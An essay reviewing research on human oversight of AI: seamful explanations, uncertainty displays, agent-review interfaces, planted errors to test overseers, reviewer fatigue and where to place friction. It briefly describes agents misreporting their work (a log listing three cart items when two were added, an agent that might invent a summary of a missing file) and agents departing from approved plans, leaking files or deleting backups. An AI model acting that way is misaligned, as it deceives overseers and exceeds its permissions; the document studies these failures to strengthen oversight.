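Chalmers and MacColl, in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, questioned whether designers need to hide seams. Sensors are always somewhat uncertain, and users who notice this can take advantage of it. For instance, someone with a map of weak Wi-Fi spots knows where to sit. In 2004, Chalmers and Areti Galani added that people can work smoothly with a system even when its seams are visible, because they learn to accommodate and use those seams.

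No system reveals everything, so its designer has to choose what to show. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper about explaining language models to non-experts, argues that the choice depends on what the user is meant to do with the information. A limit is worth showing to an overseer if knowing about it could change what they check or whether they intervene.

### One loan application on two screens

*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to AI. It defines a seam as a mismatch between what developers assumed when they built a system and the conditions in which people use it. In its example, lending software rejects an application from Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. Nadia, the loan officer, reads the software's explanation and finds nothing wrong with it. But the developers last updated the software in 2020, when applicants could have only three active loans. A 2021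 rule change raised the limit to five, so Ahmed's four loans are allowed.

An ordinary explanation could correctly list Ahmed's four loans as a reason for the rejection without showing Nadia that the limit had changed. A seamful screen would show the same rejection and reasons, plus some of the lines below. The first line comes from the example by Ehsan and colleagues, and the others are invented.

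| Seam | What the seamful screen adds | What Nadia can do |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated rule | "Limit used: three active loans. Current limit: five." | Send the application for manual review |
| Missing data | "One of two credit reports did not arrive." | Request it again |
| Low confidence | "Few past applicants resemble this one." | Give more weight to Ahmed's record with the bank |
| Handover | "Income figure copied from the branch's old system." | Compare it with a payslip |
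| Skipped step | "Employment check timed out." | Run the check |

Each line gives Nadia something to do. If every application came with twenty such lines, she would probably stop reading them, as doctors do with alerts.

Ehsan and colleagues therefore propose a way to choose which seams to show. A team first imagines how the system could fail, then asks what developers could do to cause that failure at each stage, from collecting data to updating the finished product. It writes down each seam as an expectation and the reality that differs from it, and keeps only the seams that would help a user act on the output, contest it or adapt it.

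They tried this with 43 people, who were mostly AI researchers, designers and data scientists but included five loan officers. The participants came up with 85 seams and chose to reveal 47, of which 35 arose after the system was in use. Everyone found at least one, but they had help from a facilitator and worked examples. Ehsan and colleagues call the findings formative and did not test whether loan officers made better decisions with the seams on screen. Some participants warned that a product team might want to hide seams that an ethics team wanted to show.

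A system can also show its limits by presenting contrary evidence. *Sensible AI* (2022) suggests that when software predicts a diagnosis, it could prompt the doctor to look at patients with similar data who turned out to have something else. Unlike a general warning, this gives the doctor a specific comparison to make.

### Displays of uncertainty

Low confidence is probably the easiest limit to display, since many systems already calculate a confidence score. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues showed people an AI's confidence in its predictions of strangers' incomes. People relied on the AI more when its confidence was high, as they should, but their decisions didn't become more accurate. They knew little that the AI didn't, so they had no good way to improve on a low-confidence prediction.

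Hedged wording has worked somewhat better. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and were right more often. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

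Hedges can also make people reject correct advice, because an answer given with low confidence may still be better than their own. Suppose a system marks 200 of its 1,000 outputs as doubtful, and 60% of those are right, compared with 95% of the rest. If an overseer replaces all 200 with their own answers and is right half the time, they get 100 right instead of 120. Something like this may have happened in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, where people who changed a language model's answer were right less often than the model.

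The marks are much more useful if the overseer can look up the correct answer. In this example, 80 of the system's 120 errors are among the outputs marked doubtful, so the overseer could find them by checking a fifth of the work. The other 40 errors are unmarked, and an overseer who gets used to the marks may assume that unmarked outputs are safe.

A confidence figure also reflects only what the system has data about. The lending software could assign a very high confidence figure to its rejection of Ahmed, because four loans are clearly more than three. Only somebody who knew about the rule change could have added an on-screen warning that the software didn't account for it.

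### Interfaces for people who oversee AI

An AI agent takes many steps, and any of them could go wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. The agent's interface already showed its plan, every action, summaries and screenshots, but people found all this tedious to review and missed small errors. In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, a participant read and believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, when the agent had added only two.

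The researchers then tried three kinds of summary, and people found the fewest errors with the one that showed the agent's process as a flowchart. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task reasonably, which a flowchart makes easy to believe.

The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, which makes it the most seamful. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With 12 participants, these estimates are rough, and the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, a tidy list of assumptions may make people think somebody has already checked them.

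In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked overseers to design their own interface. Twelve computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating. One blamed the layout, which looked like the exams they were used to grading.

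The participants then drew interfaces that would direct them to the cases that most needed their review, such as grades with low AI confidence or students who had narrowly failed. Two of the four groups left out the accept/reject decision for each answer so that nobody would feel obliged to judge them all. This makes sense when time is short, but the AI's grade then stands for any answer nobody opens. The designs were not built, so it's unknown whether they would have helped people catch more errors.

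Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) applied similar ideas in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. For three months, they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found this repetitive and doubted that their feedback had any effect. In week nine, the researchers made six changes.

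| Change | What they learned |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Tutors valued the control and found the work less monotonous |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
| Comments on each tutor's feedback | Tutors valued them but wanted them more often |
| A way to save conversations for later | Tutors said little about it, though one used it to raise cases with colleagues |
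| Messages to students | Some tutors used them to deal with specific errors, but students couldn't reply |
| One revision of the assistant's instructions, based on tutors' feedback | Tutors saw the purpose of the work more clearly but still doubted their continuing influence |

Tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study measured how they experienced the work rather than how many of the assistant's errors they caught. Its most useful findings concern problems an interface can't fix. Tutors had no agreed standard for how the assistant should behave, and one noticed that they had criticised it for opposite things in different conversations. Faas and colleagues conclude that somebody in the organisation has to set the standard that the interface displays. Somebody also has to act on the feedback, since overseers who see no result have less reason to look carefully.

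### Fictional weapons in real luggage

These studies don't show whether a particular overseer is still paying attention on an ordinary day. Airports check this with threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the system displays a message that the threat was fictional, and the screener inspects the bag again without the inserted picture. If the screener clears the bag, the system displays a message that they missed the threat.

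The planted threats let airports measure detection during real work. In a four-month field study published in 2023, Buser and colleagues compared screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes at a time with others who stopped after 20. Screeners detected a steady share of threats when the workload was low or average. When it was high, they sped up and missed more as time went on. An airport could use such results to decide when longer sessions are safe.

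Planting threats may also improve detection by making threats less rare. In the earlier signal detection example, the ideal overseer caught 84% of faults when one case in 100 was faulty, but only 44% when one in 1,000 was. A manager could get the same improvement by planting nine faults in every 1,000 cases, provided the overseer takes planted and real faults equally seriously. But the overseer would then raise a false alarm in about 16% of normal cases.

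That example assumed that a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which would make this many false alarms unjustified. If a miss were 990 times as bad, the new threshold would be about right. Planting threats therefore makes most sense in work such as airport screening, where a false alarm leads to a bag search and a miss could bring down an aircraft.

It's hard to confirm that planted threats help screeners find real ones, because nobody knows how many real weapons get through. The experiment by Epping and colleagues gives some indirect support, since people missed fewer cancerous cells when half their practice images were cancerous.

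### Training with failures

Letting people experience failures before they start work takes fewer resources. In 2008, Bahner and colleagues tested this on 24 people who supervised a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid fail occasionally during training. People needed to look up certain information to verify each diagnosis, and the researchers measured complacency by recording how much of it they looked up.

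The training made people check significantly more, but did not eliminate complacency. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who checked little. With only 24 people, the experiment was too small to establish whether the training also prevented commission errors. Better evidence comes from the life-support simulation by Manzey and colleagues, where students who had seen an early failure were much less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. Both failures came in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

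Training with failures has a clear advantage over keeping people alert with a less reliable or more erratic system, because the system they use at work can still be as good as possible.

### Planted errors and behavioural measures

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the output of AI agents to see whether overseers catch them. An overseer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or retrain. The planted command in Anthropic's study of permission prompts was a one-off test of this kind.

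They also suggest tracking how overseers behave. These measures are easier to collect, but each can look bad for innocent reasons.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | It falls while the approval rate stays the same | The overseer has become more skilled |
| Override rate | It falls over time | The agent has improved |
| Requests for more information | They don't rise when the stakes do | The agent already supplies what the overseer needs |

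*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, so they would have looked diligent to anyone tracking their activity, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though how often they found the defect varied a lot. The paper concludes that no single measure, whether activity, confidence or a correct final result, shows that someone is really overseeing an agent.

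Planted errors give a better measure of how well a reviewer catches mistakes because the manager knows the right answers. They also let the manager estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, or 40%, and finds 12 real ones. If real errors are equally easy to spot, there were about 30, and 18 got through. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, so between 7 and 51 real errors could have got through. A manager can therefore learn very little from one person's results in a day, though a team's results over a month are more informative.

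The same method can test the agent. A manager could ask it to summarise a deleted file and see whether it reports the problem or invents a summary.

### Objections to testing overseers

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company could reuse the data to judge their performance. They leave open how best to deal with this. One answer is to collect less data. Testing overseers with planted errors is more informative and less intrusive than recording every click, and a company could report the results for a whole team. It could also promise to use the results only for scheduling breaks and training, but overseers would have to trust that promise.

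Another objection is that people will game the measures. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. An overseer can inflate their review time by leaving a page open while doing something else, or their override count by rejecting a few harmless actions. Planted errors are harder to game because the overseer has to find them, but colleagues can warn one another. The tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues were sharing interesting conversations privately before they had a page for it.

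Planted errors may also differ from real ones. If the reviewer above catches 40% of planted errors but only 20% of real ones, then 48 real errors got through, not 18. A company can reduce this problem by planting errors its system has made before, but the test will still leave out any kind of error that nobody has noticed.

Tests can also damage trust. Tutors cared about whether their feedback reached anyone, and catching a planted error doesn't help any student. But overseers can learn from the tests how well they are doing, which some of the tutors wanted to know. A company can also tell overseers that it plants errors without telling them when, as airports do.

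The most dangerous loss of trust would occur if an overseer saw a real fault and assumed it was a test. Threat image projection limits this risk by identifying a fictional threat as soon as the screener responds. A screener who flags a bag and gets no such message knows to treat the threat as real. Software for overseeing AI agents could do the same. If the overseer approved a planted action, the software would also have to cancel it before the agent could carry it out.

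## How much friction to add and where

Forcing functions, seamful screens and planted errors take up overseers' time to help them catch more mistakes. But if the system does the task better than the overseer, friction can make the results worse, as in the chest-scan example.

### Harmful overrides

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

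The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. If people were, adding the AI improved on their results by 0.46 standard deviations. If the AI was, adding people made its results worse by 0.54. One group of researchers, using the same set-up for different tasks, found both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
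| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The last column minus the first is the number of AI errors that people corrected minus the number of new errors they introduced. People introduced four more errors than they corrected per 100 hotel reviews, but corrected 17 more than they introduced per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

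The same researchers found a similar pattern with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for studies and extract the results of 420 papers. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some of the data may be wrong.

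Experienced professionals make harmful overrides too. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and they seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to overreact less to striking events. The review *Man and machine* (2026) notes that the sample was only 62 judges, so the better group was about six people.

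Overseers may also intervene in the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

People might make better decisions about when to override a system if they learned how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the papers in the 2024 review and found tentative evidence of better results in studies that gave people this feedback. Explanations were associated with gains in studies that gave feedback and with losses in those that didn't.

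### Abandoning a better algorithm

People may stop using a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done in their programme, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some people saw how the model's earlier forecasts had turned out before they chose which forecasts would determine their bonus.

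The model outperformed people in every experiment. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's when they forecast students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked US states by airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. In three of the four experiments that compared these groups, even those who had watched the model beat the human forecaster were less likely to bet on it. People consistently lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but usually did not lose confidence in a person after seeing that person's larger errors.

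This is a problem for training with failures and for planted errors, because both show people a system's mistakes. An overseer who finds several planted errors might start rejecting good work as well. But participants in these experiments had to choose one forecaster for all the forecasts that counted, so the results don't show how people would override a system case by case.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. As a partial remedy, a company could, for example, let staff adjust a forecast by up to 5%. The cap would also limit the harm from a bad adjustment.

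### AI that outperforms doctors

AI now scores higher on many medical tasks than the doctors who might oversee it. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists three studies that also tested doctors working with AI. Those studies used GPT-4 and a version of PaLM 2, which are now old models.

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
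| Diagnostic reasoning on six written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Decisions about care in five written cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Correct diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 published cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In the first study, AI improved the doctors' score by only two points, although the model alone scored 18 points higher than they did. In the second, doctors using AI did about as well as the AI alone, so people don't always lose much of a system's advantage.

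Newer systems have larger leads. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 36.1% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. These were simulations, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the comparison did not include the specialists or medical teams who usually handle such complex cases.

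AI has also done well on real patients' records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study of cases from a Boston emergency department. On 76 of these cases, an OpenAI model working only from text gave the exact or nearly exact diagnosis at triage 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.3% for doctors, according to the *Nature Medicine* comment. On tasks like these, a rule that encourages doctors to override the AI more often could easily harm patients.

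### What average accuracy leaves out

Average accuracy counts every error equally, but some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose that in 1,000 cases doctors make 100 errors that each do 1 unit of harm. An AI makes only 50 errors, but two of them do 50 units each, so its errors do 148 units of harm. A reviewer who caught those two would reduce the harm to 48. Even if the reviewer also introduced 20 ordinary errors, the total would be 68, well below that of either the AI or the doctors alone.

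Accuracy scores may not reveal which systems make severe errors. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports a test of 31 language models on real medical consultations, in which up to 22.2% of cases involved recommendations that could cause severe harm. Safety was only moderately correlated with scores on existing AI and medical benchmarks. This is a reason to measure severe errors separately from accuracy, though it doesn't show that doctors would make fewer of them.

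A widely used system can repeat the same error everywhere. If 500 clinics use software that misses one rare form of cancer, a patient with that cancer could get the same wrong answer from a second clinic. Doctors make mistakes too, but they are less likely to all miss the same thing. An override can also help other patients if the clinic reports it and the developer fixes the software for everyone.

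Some evidence suggests that people can catch such faults. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-maltreatment hotline where a glitch made a risk-scoring tool show some wrong scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong.

Someone also has to answer for the decision. A person whom a judge detains can ask for reasons and appeal, and may reasonably want a human to be responsible. But putting a person's name on a decision doesn't ensure that they take responsibility for it. The economist Alex Albright compared bail decisions that judges made with and without algorithmic recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results suggest that judges took the advice partly because it made a mistake less damaging to them.

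The need to hold someone accountable also doesn't justify adding friction to every decision. A hospital could make a senior doctor responsible for choosing the software, monitoring its errors and handling complaints, without asking anyone to review each result.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

How often to ask a person also depends on how asking affects them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a person who reviews a coding agent's actions. A guard, which combines fixed rules with a language model, gives each action a risk score. It allows low-scoring actions and sends the rest to the reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action on the nth review is

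r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews, then loses 0.02 with each further review until reliability reaches 0.2. If C is 25, the 45th review is 20 past capacity and therefore 60% reliable. From the 65th review onwards, reliability is 20%.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions, 83 of which the guard should have sent for review or blocked. The table compares sending the optimal share of actions for review with sending all of them. A dangerous action gets through if the guard allows it or the reviewer misses it.

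| Capacity (C) | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that get through | If the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer fewer actions helps only if the guard is good at choosing them. Even a tired reviewer in this model catches a fifth of the dangerous actions they see, so each extra review can help. If C is 25 and the dangerous actions come in random order, then by the formula about 52% of them would get through if the reviewer saw all 125 actions, and about 59% if the guard picked 80 at random. A company that halves its prompts without a good way to choose which to keep could therefore make its agent less safe.

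The main limitation is that Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most planted commands even early in a session. It never recovers, as a real reviewer might after a break. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, a far larger share than in ordinary work. The model is better evidence that the optimum can be below 100% than that it is near 64%.

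### Rules for placing friction

In the earlier formula, a check was worthwhile when p × d × L, the average loss it prevents, was greater than its cost, c. If people tire as Turan assumes, a question has a second cost, a, because it makes the reviewer less reliable on later ones. The condition becomes

p × d × L > c + a

Suppose a later question concerns an action that would do 1,000 units of harm, and each extra question before it lowers the chance of catching that action by 0.02. Each extra question then adds 20 units of expected harm, so a is 20. A question that takes 1 unit of effort is therefore worth asking only if it prevents an average loss of more than 21 units.

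This favours asking about actions whose harm would be severe and hard to reverse. L is the loss that remains after any repair, so if a bad code edit would cause a loss of 100 but somebody would notice and undo it at a loss of 2, L is only 2. The rule fails when people misjudge severity. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. An organisation should therefore define the categories in advance, such as anything that deletes data, spends money or sends a message outside the company.

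A person has to answer fewer questions if they review a plan or a batch of related actions instead of each step. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together. Seeing the changes together can also reveal a problem that no single step would. But an agent may depart from an approved plan, so the software needs to enforce the plan's limits and ask again before the agent exceeds them. A batch review comes too late to stop an irreversible action, and a batch can be so large that nobody reads it properly.

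Software can do routine checks that need no judgement, such as whether tests pass or an address is on the customer list. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the planted commands than the testers did. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, though this analysis was exploratory. However, when an automated check raises no warning, overseers may assume it has approved things it never examined. An approval screen should therefore show what the software checked and what it did not.

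Making actions easy to undo gives people more time to notice a mistake. A company can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes or keep deleted records for 30 days. When Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were that agents should be bounded, observable or reversible. But undoing works only if somebody notices the mistake before the period ends. A backup is also little protection if the agent has permission to delete it.

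Stopping an agent should be easier than approving its actions. An overseer should be able to pause it with one click and no explanation, while approving a severe action should require them to examine evidence. A pause doesn't replace the system's answer with the overseer's, so it differs from the harmful overrides found by Vaccaro and colleagues. The rule is less suitable where delay does harm, as it can in emergency medicine.

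### Four actions in one task

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a bug that charged 312 customers twice, delete the duplicate charges from the shop's database, and email those customers an apology. The agent reads 40 files, makes 15 code edits, runs one deletion, and sends one batch of emails.

If the agent asked permission for all 57 actions in that order, the deletion would be the 56th question. In Turan's model with a capacity of 25, the developer would be 38% reliable by then. Under the rules above, the developer approves a short plan that limits what the agent may touch, then answers three more questions.

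| Action | Main danger | Can someone undo it? | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The agent sees passwords or private data | Not if the data leaves the company | No question for project files, but software blocks files that contain secrets |
| Edit code | A new bug | Yes, from an earlier version | Automatic tests, then one review of all 15 edits before release |
| Delete records | The shop loses genuine records | Only if it has a copy | Software makes a copy, then the developer checks what the agent will delete |
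| Send emails | Customers receive false or private information | Not after delivery | The developer reviews the message and recipients, then software holds the emails for ten minutes |

For the deletion, the developer looks up the duplicates in the payment company's records and enters the number they expect, 312. The software then shows that the agent's command would delete 624 records, because the agent has selected each customer's genuine charge as well as the duplicate. The developer can catch this error without understanding the command, because the payment company's records are independent of the agent.

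The developer couldn't tell from the number alone that a command had selected the wrong 312 records, so the screen should also show a few examples to compare with the payment records. The copy protects against errors that both checks miss.

The emails should go out last, because the developer may discover a mistake in the fix or the deletion before customers hear about it. The email review should also list any files the agent used to write the message, in case it copied private data from one. Software also has to control other ways of sending data out, such as uploads, or the agent could leak a file without sending an email.

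The developer may be worse than the agent at judging the code, so asking them to approve each edit could lead to harmful overrides. But they are better placed to judge the deletion, because they have records the agent hasn't seen. Like the better bail judges, they have a reason to disagree with the system even if it is generally more accurate than they are.

These rules may not save time. Fifty-seven short prompts would take about 15 minutes if the developer spent 16 seconds on each, as people did in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Four careful reviews could easily take longer. But the developer would spend more of their review time on the deletion and the emails, which can do lasting harm.

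### Who pays for friction

Friction takes the developer's time on every task, while much of the harm from a mistake falls on the shop and its customers, so the developer may switch off questions that the shop would want to keep. The developer also benefits from approving the agent's work, since approval finishes the task. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving the review to someone who doesn't gain from approving the work. For a small shop, this could mean paying a second developer to review deletions.

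Vendors have their own reasons to remove friction. Users tend to dislike forcing functions, and Mitchell and colleagues note that companies often evaluate agents by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users disapprove. A useful interruption can therefore make an agent score worse on both measures.

Customers may also find it hard to see the benefit of friction. Suppose one agent asks four questions per task and a rival asks none, and the questions would prevent a serious mistake in one task out of 2,000. A company that tries both on 50 tasks has about a 98% chance of seeing no such mistake. It will probably conclude that the rival is faster and just as safe, so a vendor that keeps the questions could lose the sale.

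Some of the work that friction creates can move from users to developers. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* contrasts two measures at X, formerly Twitter. One prompted users to read an article before sharing it. The other invited outsiders to look for bias in the company's image-cropping algorithm, which made developers re-examine their own work. If 100,000 people each spend ten seconds a day on a warning, together they spend about 278 hours a day. A vendor that spent 500 hours building a reliable undo button could make some of those warnings unnecessary, but it would have to pay for that work.

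An employer can change these incentives by counting review as part of the job and dropping output targets that discourage it, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. It could also prevent staff from turning off prompts about deletions and outgoing messages, while letting them turn off the rest. If staff couldn't turn off any prompts, more of them might move their work to an agent the employer doesn't control.
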